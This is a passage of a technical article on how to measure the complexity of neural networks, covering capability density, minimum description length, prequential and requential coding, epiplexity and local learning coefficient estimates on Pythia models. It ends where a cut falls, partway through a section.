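The number of parameters needed for a given benchmark score has fallen quickly. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures this using reference models whose scores show how performance depends on size. A newer model's effective parameter size is the size of a reference model that would perform equally well, and its capability density is that size divided by its actual parameter count. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Among recent open models, the highest densities doubled about every three months. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) gives a doubling time of 3.3 months, from a fit to 29 models, or a twelvefold increase in a year. Tsinghua University, where the researchers work, attributes the increase to better architectures, training algorithms and data processing.

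This trend is a serious problem for using d to measure capability, but less of one for the storage view, which only requires information per parameter to stay roughly constant. Li tested this by fitting scores on the obscure questions to both size and release date for 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If factual recall had followed the densing law, models of a fixed size would have gained 1.29 percentage points a month. They gained 0.13, with a 95 percent interval from −0.04 to 0.33.

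Published benchmark scores show the same contrast between facts and reasoning. At a fixed size, scores rose by about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and by 0.6 on MMLU. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, they rose by only 0.03, although Li had scores for just ten models. Some of the increase on the reasoning tests may come from training on similar questions, since developers closely watch well-known benchmarks.

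Li concludes that factual knowledge does not compress, but the data are also consistent with modest progress. At the top of the interval, 0.33 points a month, a year's improvement would equal the gain from having about 1.8 times as many parameters. Newer models also refuse more often, which could hide some improvement. Even so, recall per parameter has grown far more slowly, if at all, than capability density. A small recent model can match a much larger old one on reasoning tests while its knowledge of obscure facts is little better than that of an old model its own size.

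## The view that complexity is the length of the shortest adequate description

On the description-length view, a network's complexity is the length of the shortest description that reproduces its behaviour closely enough, however many weights it has. Parameter count is a suitable measure when a network learns random tokens or obscure founding years, because these can't be described more briefly. But most of what a network learns has patterns, which allow a shorter description.

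### Shortest programs, and why nobody can find them

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x, because an interpreter of fixed length lets a program in one language run in another. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. Fewer than 2^(n−10) programs are shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one n-bit string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

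No program can compute K(x) for every x. Suppose a 100,000-bit program could. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But this program would be a description of that string much shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Trying all the shorter programs does not help either, because some of them run forever and there is no general way to tell which.

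*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a stronger result that Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974. Every formal proof system has a limit L such that it cannot prove K(x) > L for any particular string x, although nearly all strings are that complex. For typical programming languages, L is often at most a few thousand bits, so nobody can expect to prove that a particular trained network needs even a million bits. A compressor gives only an upper bound on a network's complexity, so its failure to compress the network further does not prove that the network is complex.

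### Bits for the model plus bits for the data

In 1978, Jorma Rissanen turned the idea into a usable rule, the minimum description length principle (MDL). Someone who wants to send data x to a receiver can first send a model H and then send the data in a code based on the model's predictions. The best model minimises the total,

L(H) + log₂ 1/P(x|H)

where L(H) is the number of bits for the model and P(x|H) is the probability it gives to the data. For a language model, the data part is just the loss in bits, added up over all the tokens.

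Suppose a sender wants to transmit the results of 10,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. At one bit per toss, the message takes 10,000 bits. A code based on a 70 percent chance of heads needs 8,813 bits, plus a few bits to tell the receiver the percentage. If the sender uses only two bits for the percentage, there are four possible values, and the closest might be 62.5 percent. Using that value instead of 70 percent lengthens the encoded tosses by 179 bits. Twenty bits would specify the percentage far more precisely than the tosses can justify, so most of the extra bits would be wasted.

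The rule also determines how much error to tolerate, a choice that pruning and quantization leave to the experimenter. Adding a bit to the description of the model is worthwhile if it shortens the description of the data by more than one bit. For 15 trillion training tokens, a rise in loss of 0.001 bits per token adds 15 billion bits to the description of the data. This amount grows with the number of tokens, so a larger dataset justifies a more detailed model.

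### Half a log n per parameter

How many bits does a parameter deserve? Suppose that it lies somewhere in a range of width R, and that the sender rounds it to a grid with step s. There are R/s grid points, so the parameter costs log₂(R/s) bits. As in the second-order formula for pruning, moving the parameter by δ from its best value raises the average loss by about ½Jδ², where J is the curvature and the loss is in natural units (nats, each worth 1.44 bits). Rounding errors spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2 have an average square of s²/12. For n data points, the total cost of having this parameter is therefore about

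log₂(R/s) + nJs²/(24 ln 2)

bits. A finer grid raises the first term and lowers the second. The sum is smallest at s = √(12/(nJ)), so the best precision is proportional to one over the square root of n. At that step, the second term is always 0.7 bits, and the first is ½ log₂ n plus a constant that depends on R and J. For the coin, the best step is about 0.016, which gives 63 possible values and takes six bits.

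Describing a model with d parameters takes about (d/2) log₂ n bits, where n is the number of data points, which gives parameter counting a respectable basis. Gideon Schwarz derived the same term from Bayesian statistics in 1978, and statisticians still use it to choose between models.

The derivation assumes that J is positive for every parameter and every combination of parameters, that there are enough data to determine them all, and that the loss is shaped like a bowl over distances as large as s. If J is zero, the step can be as wide as the whole range and the parameter needs no bits. Maddox and colleagues found that trained networks have many such directions. The formula also gives absurdly high values for large networks. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, ½ log₂ n is 22 bits per parameter, more than the 16 bits in which developers normally store each one, and far more than the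 four that often suffice. The singular version of the two-part code replaces d/2 with the learning coefficient, which can be much smaller.

In 1993, Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp applied the two-part code to neural networks and let the number of bits vary from weight to weight. In *Keeping the Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, they added random noise to each weight and let training adjust the amount. A weight that works with a lot of noise needs little precision, so it takes fewer bits to send. If sender and receiver expect weights to be normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a weight of 0.5 takes 6.1 bits when it tolerates noise of 0.01 and 0.6 bits when it tolerates noise of 0.5.

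These code lengths are shorter than an estimate based on rounding, because any of the acceptable noisy values will do. The sender can use part of another message to choose the value, and the receiver can later work out that part from the value chosen. Researchers call this the bits-back argument.

### Sending the data and no weights

Prequential coding, which goes back to work by Philip Dawid and Rissanen in 1984, avoids sending weights altogether:

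1. The sender and the receiver start with the same untrained network, the same training program and the same random seed.
2. The sender encodes the first batch of data using the untrained network's predictions. The receiver, who has the same network, can decode it.
3. Both train their networks on that batch, and so end up with identical new weights.
4. The sender encodes the next batch using the new network's predictions, and so on to the end of the data.

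The receiver then has all the data and the trained network. The total length of the description is the loss on each batch, measured before the network trains on it and summed over the run. This sum is the area under the loss curve, and it has no term for the parameter count.

In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier found that codes of Hinton and van Camp's type compressed image labels surprisingly badly, while prequential codes did much better. Earlier estimates of the description length of the weights had therefore overstated the complexity of deep networks.

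A prequential code describes the data and the network together. To estimate the network's share, researchers subtract the number of bits needed to encode the data if the receiver already had the final network. Suppose the loss over a million tokens is 8 bits per token for the first quarter, 5 for the second quarter and 4 from then on. The whole code takes 5.25 million bits and the final network would encode the same data in 4 million, so the estimate for the network is 1.25 million bits, which is the area between the loss curve and its final level. Both totals are upper bounds, but Finzi and colleagues point out that the difference between two upper bounds need not be an upper bound on anything.

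### A short recipe for a network of any size

Someone who already has the training data can describe the finished network briefly. The training program, the random seed and the order of the data determine every weight, as long as the computer's arithmetic is reproducible. A one-megabyte program is 8 million bits long, while the weights of a trillion-parameter network take up 16 trillion bits. Widening a layer from 4,096 units to 8,192 changes only one number in the program. Given the data, the complexity of the weights therefore hardly depends on the parameter count.

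If the training data are not given in advance, the recipe must include them, which would make it much longer than the network it describes. Compressed to 2.5 bits per token, 15 trillion tokens take 37.5 trillion bits, nearly 300 times as many as the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model in 16-bit form.

In a few cases there are no data to send. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Finzi and colleagues note that a few hundred bytes can encode the rules of chess and that the training algorithm is also short, yet the resulting network has tens of millions of parameters. The network's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore tiny. This is of little use for understanding what the network has learned about chess, because K(x) does not count the computation needed to run the program, and getting from the rules and algorithm to the strategy takes thousands of hours on specialised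 processors.

### What exact symmetries save

A more modest way to shorten a description is to leave out choices that make no difference. The hidden units of a layer can be put in any order without changing the network's outputs, as long as their incoming and outgoing weights move with them. A layer with 4,096 hidden units has 4,096! equivalent orders, and a sender who may use any of them saves log₂(4,096!) bits, or about 43,000.

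If the layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it contains 33.6 million weights, or 537 million bits at 16 bits each. Reordering saves 0.008 percent of this. With ReLU units, one can also multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. Fixing that scale removes one number per unit and saves about 66,000 more bits, bringing the total saving to 0.02 percent.

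So exact symmetries cannot explain why networks compress several-fold. The larger savings must come from changes that slightly alter the network's behaviour, or from patterns that training created in the weights.

### From a short description to a guarantee

A short description of a network also limits how much worse it can do on new data than on its training data. For a single model chosen in advance, the chance that luck makes its training error look much better than its true error is small and easy to calculate. The trouble is that training picks the best of a vast number of models, and one of them may well have been lucky. But few models have short descriptions. If each model gets a share of the permitted risk δ in proportion to 2^(−L), where L is its code length in bits, the shares add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model then satisfies

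true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

for n independent examples and an error between 0 and 1. With a million examples and δ = 0.01, a classifier that compresses to 10,000 bits has a true error at most 5.9 percentage points above its training error. At a million bits, the allowance is 59 points and the guarantee is worth very little. The code has to be fixed before anyone sees the data, so the recipe that starts from the training data does not qualify.

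For language models, the bound is difficult to apply because neighbouring tokens are not independent. Sanae Lotfi and others avoided this problem in 2023 by treating each document as one example. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) report in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. The 2023 bound therefore required compressing the model more than a hundredfold, and Lotfi and others did this by combining LoRA with training in a random subspace. The bound was better than one for random guessing, but the compression made the model perform much worse.

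In 2024, Lotfi and others used tokens as the examples instead, which makes the number of examples, n, far larger. But the guarantee became narrower. It compares the loss on each training token with the expected loss if that token were drawn again after the same preceding text, so it does not cover new preceding text.

Finzi and colleagues tightened this version. Their bound depends on C, the model's code length in nats divided by the number of training tokens. The main term in the earlier bound grew with the square root of C, and in theirs it grows with C itself:

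loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + rounding loss

Here V is the vocabulary size and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. In their example, V is 50,000 and there are 20 training tokens and 3 bits per parameter, so C is about 1/9. The training loss is about 2 nats per token, and the terms after it add up to about 1.8. Guessing at random would give a loss of about 11.

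Twenty tokens per parameter is roughly the compute-optimal ratio, meaning the division of a computing budget between model size and data that gives the lowest loss. If every parameter costs the same number of bits, C is the same for a small model and a large one on this path, and the biggest terms in the bound never shrink. Finzi and colleagues therefore looked for signs that the information per parameter falls. They calculated the area above the final loss for the Pythia models and found that it grew roughly as

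600,000 × N^0.5 bits

for N parameters, with an uncertainty of 0.1 in the exponent. This is 72 bits per parameter at 70 million parameters and about 7 at 7 billion. Over the range they tested, simply storing each parameter in 4 bits gave a smaller total, so the estimate is not yet useful as a measure of size. But the fitted curve would drop below 4 bits per parameter at somewhere between 20 and 30 billion parameters. The crossing point depends heavily on the exponent, and nobody had measured a model on the far side of it. The slope is more convincing than the level: the models seemed to take in information more slowly than they gained parameters.

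### Structure and randomness

Kolmogorov complexity treats a million random bits as extremely complex, although there is nothing in them to learn. It treats AlphaZero as simple because it allows unlimited computing time. In 2026, Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure, epiplexity, that is meant to correct both faults. Among all programs that can both calculate the probabilities of the data X and generate samples within a time limit T, take the program P* that minimises the two-part total

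|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over possible datasets. The epiplexity of X is the length of P*. The data part that remains is the time-bounded entropy, or the randomness that P* cannot predict away. The first is structure and the second is noise, as they appear to an observer with that much computing time.

A pseudorandom generator can stretch a secret 256-bit seed into a million random-looking bits. The output has a Kolmogorov complexity of only 256 bits plus the length of the generator's program. If the generator is secure, no fast program can predict the output, so its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and its epiplexity is close to zero.

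Finzi and colleagues also tested data that were partly predictable. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that are each on or off, and a table of eight entries gives each cell's next state from its own state and its two neighbours'. The whole rule therefore takes eight bits. They trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps:

- Under rule 15, the loss fell almost at once, and the data had little structure or randomness.
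- Under rule 30, the loss never fell, and the data were all randomness.
- Under rule 54, the loss fell slowly throughout training, and the data had the most structure.

All three rules have the same length, so the length of a generating rule does not determine how much a network has to learn to predict its results.

More computing time can also shorten the best description. When Finzi and colleagues trained models to predict 64 steps of rule 54 directly, the models gradually learned more structure. Other models wrote out intermediate rows before the final one. Beyond a certain computing budget, the models that wrote out rows did better and their epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because they had learned the short rule and applied it repeatedly. A network with too little computing time per answer may therefore need a long list of shortcuts, while a network with enough time needs only the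 eight bits that specify the rule.

Epiplexity can be estimated from the area under the training loss curve and above the final loss, or by requential coding, which is more rigorous and gives values several times smaller but takes two to ten times as long to calculate. The two methods usually rank datasets in the same order. On 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images, text had the most structure and images the least, although the images contained the most information in total. Over 99 percent of the information in the images was randomness, such as the exact shade of each pixel.

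For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues used published formulas for how the loss falls with model size and data. With the formulas' constants for language, the best model for a trillion tokens and 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (about what Meta used to train its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3) would have about 1.4 trillion parameters. The structure comes to about 80 billion bits and the randomness to 2.7 trillion, so structure is about 3 percent of the total. That is 0.06 bits of structure per parameter, a sixtieth of the storage capacity that Morris and colleagues found. With unlimited computing time, the estimate of structure is about 90 billion bits for language and between 1 and 5 billion for the same number of tokens from raw images. All of these values are extrapolations from fitted curves and rely on the less rigorous estimator.

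Epiplexity measures how much structure there is, but not what that structure is useful for. In *Compositional Objectives*, Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026) studied a simplified score, based on epiplexity, that others had proposed as a training goal for image networks. They constructed two internal representations with identical scores and found that a linear model could classify perfectly using one but could only guess using the other.

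### Larger networks with shorter descriptions

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) measures compressed size more rigorously than the area under a loss curve does. A prequential code has to reproduce the exact training data, and most of its bits encode randomness that the network never learns. At 4 bits per token, encoding 2 billion tokens takes 8 billion bits, while the weights of a 100-million-parameter model take 3.2 billion even at 32 bits each. The receiver does not need that exact data, because training would have worked about as well on a different sample of similar text.

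Requential coding uses two networks, a teacher that trains on real data and a student that the code describes. At each step, the student generates a numbered list of possible training batches from its own predictions, using a random seed that sender and receiver share. The sender picks a batch in a way that makes it a fair sample from the teacher, and sends only its number. The receiver generates the same batch and trains on it.

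Each step takes about KL(Q‖P) bits, where Q is the teacher's distribution, P is the student's, and KL is the average of log₂(Q/P) over samples from the teacher. If the teacher typically gives a batch a thousand times the probability that the student does, the sender has to look through about a thousand proposals, and the chosen proposal's number takes about ten bits. If the two networks agree, the step takes almost no bits, however random the text is.

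Nobody sends networks this way because the search would be too large. For a batch of 500,000 tokens, even a disagreement of 0.01 bits per token comes to 5,000 bits, so the sender would have to search about 2^5,000 proposals. The code's length can be computed without this search, by training the student on samples from the teacher and adding up the disagreements.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on models with 100 million parameters, trained on 2 billion tokens of text or images. It needed 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than prequential coding, and the total code length was less than 4 bits per parameter. For language models at the compute-optimal ratio, the code length was near 1 bit per parameter, and this figure fell steadily with model size once they excluded the smallest models. This confirms, with a valid code, the trend that the Pythia estimate suggested.

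They then compared models of different sizes at the same loss. On ordinary web text, they used models whose parameter counts varied about a hundredfold, up to a billion, and the larger models needed fewer bits to reach a given loss. Averaging the predictions of up to eight 77-million-parameter models also shortened the code for a given loss, even though it raised the total parameter count. By this measure, the larger of two networks with equal loss is simpler, so parameter count ranks their complexity in the wrong order.

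Some of this advantage comes from computing power, because the receiver has to run a larger network to decode a larger network. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a large network might also help compress a small one by encoding its training data. If so, the gap between large and small networks would narrow.

The shorter codes also give tighter guarantees. For a 247-million-parameter model trained on individual characters, the bound on the difference between training loss and expected loss was 0.26 nats. The same formula with 4 bits per parameter gives more than 1.1 nats, even if rounding does not worsen the model. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the code kept growing faster than the training loss fell, and the bound was best after about one pass through the data.

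These lengths are for the student, which learned from the teacher's samples rather than the real data. Calculating them from a finished set of weights alone requires a new training run. They are still upper bounds, and probably loose ones, because every training step adds to the code even though the network may forget some of what it learned early on.

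## The view that complexity is the shape of the loss around the trained weights

The classical penalty of half of log n bits per parameter can be far too high for trained networks, because many changes to their weights have little or no effect on the predictions, a property called degeneracy. On the loss-shape view, a network's complexity is how tightly the loss constrains its weights. One can in principle measure this on a trained network without deleting anything or retraining it.

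### Counting steep directions

The simplest measure starts from the Hessian, the table of curvatures that the second-order pruning methods use. One can rotate the axes of weight space so that, for small movements, the d new axes do not interact. The curvatures along these axes are the Hessian's eigenvalues, h₁ to h_d. If an eigenvalue is large, a small movement along its axis raises the loss sharply, and if it is zero, the loss stays flat for small movements.

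Counting every eigenvalue above zero would give a barely curved direction the same standing as a very steep one. In 1992, David MacKay proposed a graded count instead, which Maddox and colleagues later applied to modern networks under the name effective dimensionality:

N_eff = Σᵢ hᵢ / (hᵢ + α)

A larger α means that one expected the weights to lie in a narrower range before seeing any data. A direction with a curvature far above α adds almost 1 to the count, and one with a curvature far below α adds almost nothing. If five directions have curvatures of 1,000, 100, 10, 1 and 0.1, the count is 2.5 when α is 10, 3.5 when α is 1, and 4.4 when α is 0.1. Adding a million directions with zero curvature would not change these counts.

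When Maddox and colleagues widened image networks, effective dimensionality fell along with the test loss past the peak of double descent. So effective dimensionality, unlike the parameter count d, can fall as parameters are added. Its weaknesses are that its value depends on the choice of α and that it relies on curvature alone.

### What curvature misses

Curvature can mislead when a network has two copies of the same function. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give a two-parameter example. The output is a + b − ab, and training has set both a and b to 1, so the output is 1. Setting either parameter to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero changes it to 0. With u = 1 − a and v = 1 − b, the output is 1 − uv and the squared error is u²v². Every second derivative of u²v² is zero at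 the trained point, so the effective dimensionality is zero for any α. Yet the parameters are still constrained, because moving both away from 1 increases the error.

The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed a theory for such cases, called singular learning theory. In place of curvature it uses volume. Take all the weight settings near the trained ones whose loss is within ε of the minimum, and call their volume V(ε). As ε goes to zero, this volume follows the law

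V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity, which is 1 in simple cases. When one considers only the neighbourhood of one trained set of weights, λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, an introductory post, argues that this number, and not the total number of parameters, is the right effective dimension for networks.

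| Loss near the minimum | Parameters | Length or area within ε | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1 | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 1 | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| u² + v² | 2 | πε | 1 |
| (u + v)² | 2 | proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| u²v² | 2 | roughly proportional to ε^(1/2) · log(1/ε) | 1/2 |

Making the tolerance 10,000 times stricter shrinks the acceptable range for w 100-fold when the loss is w², but only tenfold when it is w⁴. The loss (u + v)² has two parameters but depends only on their sum, so the acceptable region is a long strip whose width shrinks at the same rate as the range for w². More generally, each halving of the tolerance divides the acceptable volume by 2^λ, so specifying acceptable weights takes λ more bits.

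When the loss has positive curvature in every direction, λ is d/2, however steep the loss is. Both 1,000w² and 0.001w² have a λ of 1/2, because λ describes only how fast the region shrinks, not how large it is.

The Hessian does set limits on λ. If ρ of its d eigenvalues are above zero, each of those directions contributes a half. In the remaining directions the loss has no second-order term. It has no third-order term there either, since that would take the loss below its minimum on one side. Those directions therefore add at most a quarter each:

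ρ/2 ≤ λ ≤ ρ/2 + (d − ρ)/4

For a network with a billion parameters and ten million nonzero eigenvalues, λ would be between 5 million and 252.5 million. Ji and colleagues prove that λ equals the lower limit if the number of independent ways in which the weights can change the predictions is the same throughout a neighbourhood of the trained weights. In that case, λ is half that number.

### A network with a known value

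In 2005, Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe worked out λ exactly for two-layer linear networks, which have no ReLU or similar function between the layers. Suppose that such a network has ten inputs, ten outputs and H hidden units, and no biases. It has d = 20H parameters, and it can only compute a ten by ten matrix. If the matrix that fits the data has rank r, and s stands for H + r, their formula becomes

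λ = s(40 − s)/8

for s up to 20, plus 1/8 if s is odd. For larger s, λ stays at 50. The table gives the values for a matrix of rank 1.

| Hidden units | Parameters, d | d/2 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 100 | 50 | 25.5 |
| 10 | 200 | 100 | 40 |
| 19 | 380 | 190 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 50 |

With 1,000 hidden units, λ is 50, which is 200 times smaller than d/2, and adding more units no longer raises it. This limit is half the number of entries in the matrix, because the weights can affect only those entries.

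A rank-1 matrix of this size has 19 degrees of freedom, and the network with one hidden unit has a λ of half that, 9.5. The larger networks compute the same function but have a higher λ, because the contributions of their spare units still have to cancel or stay small. The learning coefficient therefore depends on the architecture as well as the function. It can also increase much less than the function's degrees of freedom. In the network with ten hidden units, λ is 40 for a matrix of rank 1 and 50 for a matrix of rank 10, which has about five times as many degrees of freedom.

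### A code that charges λ log n

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, used λ to build a two-part code for networks with degeneracy. The sender and the receiver agree on a finite list of reference models, chosen so that every setting of the weights gives predictions within a tolerance ε of one of them. The code for a reference model has the length

log₂ (volume of all permitted settings / volume of settings within ε of that model)

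so a model that takes up about a thousandth of the permitted volume costs 10 bits. Models that many different weight settings can produce get the shortest codes.

As in the classical code, the best tolerance for n data points is proportional to 1/n. At that tolerance the volume shrinks roughly like n^(−λ), and the whole message is longer than the best possible code for the data by

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a constant

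The leading term, λ log n, replaces the classical (d/2) log n. The two are equal for the biased coin, which has one parameter and a λ of 1/2. For the linear network with 1,000 hidden units and a million examples, the classical term is about 199,000 bits and the new one is about 1,000 bits.

The proof requires that the network can represent the true distribution of the data exactly, that data points are independent, and that no probability falls below some fixed minimum. Neighbouring words are not independent, so Urdshals and colleagues treat each chunk of text that fills a model's input as a single data point. This roughly matches how developers feed text to a model in its main training. They note that the theory does not yet cover abilities a model gains from later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

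The constant is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to measure complexity in bits. It does not grow with n, but under the theorem it could still grow with d.

### Memorising, generalising and grokking

The same code can compare two solutions in one network. A solution with an average loss of L takes about nL + λ log n nats to describe n data points. Suppose one solution has a λ of 40, and another has a λ of 50 and a loss 0.01 nats lower per data point. The first has the shorter code up to about 9,100 data points, after which the second does. So as the data grow, the preferred solution can change abruptly from a simple, less accurate one to a complex, more accurate one. Watanabe calls such changes phase transitions.

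In 2023, Chen and others tracked the loss and the local learning coefficient (LLC) in a toy network built for studying superposition. The loss fell as the LLC rose, both when they updated the network by Bayes' rule on more and more data and when they trained it in the ordinary way for longer. According to Urdshals and colleagues, a mature theory exists only for the Bayesian case.

Grokking, the late switch from memorised answers to a general rule, seems to run in the opposite direction. Both solutions fit the training examples, so their training losses are nearly equal and the comparison depends on λ. If the rule's λ were lower by 20, then at a tolerance of 0.001 nats, ignoring constant factors, the region of good weights around it would be about 10^60 times larger. A procedure that picked weights in proportion to volume would almost always pick the rule.

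Ordinary training does not pick weights that way, and Song and Ye's experiments suggest that large models memorise first because they can do it quickly. A lower λ might explain why a network eventually settles on the rule, but it cannot explain how long that takes.

A short rule also doesn't guarantee a low λ. The coefficient depends on how many independent ways a change to the weights can worsen the answers, and a network that computes thousands of answers by one rule may still have weights that can worsen them separately. As a small-scale example, the linear network with ten hidden units has a λ of 40, although 19 numbers are enough to specify the rank-1 matrix.

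### Estimating λ by disturbing the weights

Exact formulas exist only for a few simple architectures, so for other networks researchers estimate λ. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2025), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, proposed a method that disturbs the trained weights w* at random and records how much the loss rises. It draws new settings w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²)

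and then calculates

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the draws − loss at w*)

Here nβ controls how strongly the draws favour settings with low loss, and γ controls how strongly they stay near the trained weights.

This works because the volume law determines the average rise. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the settings whose loss is about ε above the minimum have a volume proportional to ε^(λ−1). The sampling formula multiplies this by e^(−nβε), so the average rise is λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ. If γ is small enough to ignore, the result is 1/2 for the loss w² and 1/4 for w⁴, whatever the value of nβ.

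When γ does matter and the loss is shaped like a bowl, the estimate becomes

λ̂ = ½ Σᵢ hᵢ / (hᵢ + α), with α = γ/(nβ)

When the loss is quadratic, the LLC estimate is exactly half of the effective dimensionality, MacKay's older count. Apart from that factor of one half, the two can therefore differ only to the extent that the loss is not quadratic over the distance the draws cover.

Nobody can draw directly from this distribution when a network has millions of weights, so Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). SGLD repeatedly moves the weights a small step down the slope of the loss, calculated on a few examples, and adds random noise to every weight. They applied the method to image networks, transformers, and linear networks with many layers and up to 100 million parameters. The estimates can be accurate for these linear networks, where exact values are available.

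The settings are largely a matter of judgement. In theory, β should be 1/log n, but Urdshals and colleagues could not get stable estimates that way. For their language models they fixed nβ at 30 and γ at 300, which would make α equal to 10 if the loss were bowl-shaped. They ran four separate chains of 200 noisy steps each, or 100 steps for models with a billion or more parameters, and varied the step size with model size. One estimate for a 6.9-billion-parameter model took about three and a half hours on a high-end processor.

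### Rounding the Pythia models

If λ measures how tightly the loss confines the weights, networks with a higher λ should tolerate less rounding. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using copies saved between steps 2,000 and 90,000 of training. They left out later copies because training appeared to have become unstable.

For each copy, they estimated the LLC and then rounded every weight to an evenly spaced grid, clipping the largest weights at whatever point gave the lowest loss. They looked for the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5 nats per token. This tolerance is generous, since it lets perplexity grow by a factor of up to about 1.65, but they report similar results with other tolerances.

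Copies with a higher LLC needed finer grids. Over a wide range of training steps, the number of grid values a model needed rose almost linearly with its LLC, with an R² of at least 0.98 (an R² of 1 means all the points lie exactly on the line). Urdshals and colleagues chose to leave out of each fit the copies for which the relationship was not linear.

Other kinds of compression gave weaker results:

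- When they truncated the singular values of some of the weight matrices, models with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less truncation, but in the largest model the relationship disappeared late in training.
- When they added random noise in proportion to each weight, a higher LLC mostly went with less tolerance for noise. With noise of the same size for every weight, the pattern was less clear.
- When they removed attention heads at random and retrained the model, the loss changed so erratically that they did not compare it with the LLC.

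Even the rounding result is weaker than the fits suggest. In nearly all the models, both quantities rise steadily during training, and any two steadily rising quantities will correlate strongly. The Pythia developers also lowered the learning rate during training. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found in other models that lowering it increases both curvature and rounding damage, so the learning rate could be driving both quantities that Urdshals and colleagues compared. A stronger test would compare models trained for the same length of time at different learning rates, or models of different sizes. Urdshals and colleagues avoid comparing models of different sizes because they do not fully understand how the sampler's settings affect the estimates.

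The straight line is also not what the theory predicts. By their own derivation, the bits needed per weight should be

log₂ (number of grid values) ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

so the logarithm of the number of grid values should rise in a straight line with λ, and the number itself should rise exponentially. Their graph shows the number itself. Over a short range the two are hard to tell apart: if the number of grid values doubled across the range of a fit, an exact exponential would still give a straight-line R² of 0.99. The fits are therefore compatible with the formula but do not confirm it.

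The formula also fails to predict how many bits a model needs. At a tolerance of 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula gives λ/d bits per weight. Even the highest possible λ, d/2, would give only half a bit. With a λ of 300 and 6.9 billion weights, the formula gives about 0.00000004 bits per weight, whereas a rounded Pythia model usually needs a few. The constants that the derivation drops must account for nearly all of those bits.

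### A language model in one kilobyte

Urdshals and colleagues report that their LLC estimates are in the hundreds, for models with millions to billions of parameters, and they call such values unrealistic. Putting them into the two-part code shows why. The Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 150 million chunks of 2,048 tokens. With a λ of 300,

λ log₂ n ≈ 300 × 27.2 ≈ 8,150 bits

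which is about one kilobyte, the space that 170 words of plain text take up. At 16 bits each, the weights of the largest model take up 13.8 gigabytes. No one believes that a kilobyte could specify a language model that can write English and recall facts.

One possible explanation is the constant that the code leaves out. If that constant were just one bit per weight, it would add 6.9 billion bits, and the 8,150 bits that depend on n would be negligible. Even a correct λ would then be almost no help in estimating the total description length.

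The estimates are probably also wrong. Since λ̂ is nβ times the average rise in loss, and nβ was 30, an estimate of 300 means that the disturbed networks' loss was on average 10 nats per token higher than the trained network's. A model that gave every one of Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of only 10.8 nats. If the trained model's loss is 2.5 nats, a disturbance that reduced the network to uniform guessing would produce an estimate of about 250, whatever the number of parameters. One would therefore expect estimates in the hundreds from a sampler that had largely destroyed the network's abilities. Such estimates provide little information about the weights that are almost as good as the trained ones, which are the only weights that matter for λ.

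### How far the sampler moves the weights

Ji and colleagues found the same problem by measuring how far the draws move. In Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters, SGLD under standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they held the weights close enough to their trained values to preserve the predictions, the draws depended almost entirely on the term that held them there and hardly at all on the loss.

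They therefore measured the loss differently, by disturbing one of the model's 128 attention heads or 16 feed-forward blocks at a time and keeping only the disturbances that left the predictions nearly unchanged. Among other conditions, the average KL divergence between the old and new predictions could not exceed 0.02 nats. They repeated this on all 154 published copies of the model from different points in training. They chose the task of predicting closing brackets in strings of nested brackets because they could identify, by separate experiments, the 26 components the model uses for it.

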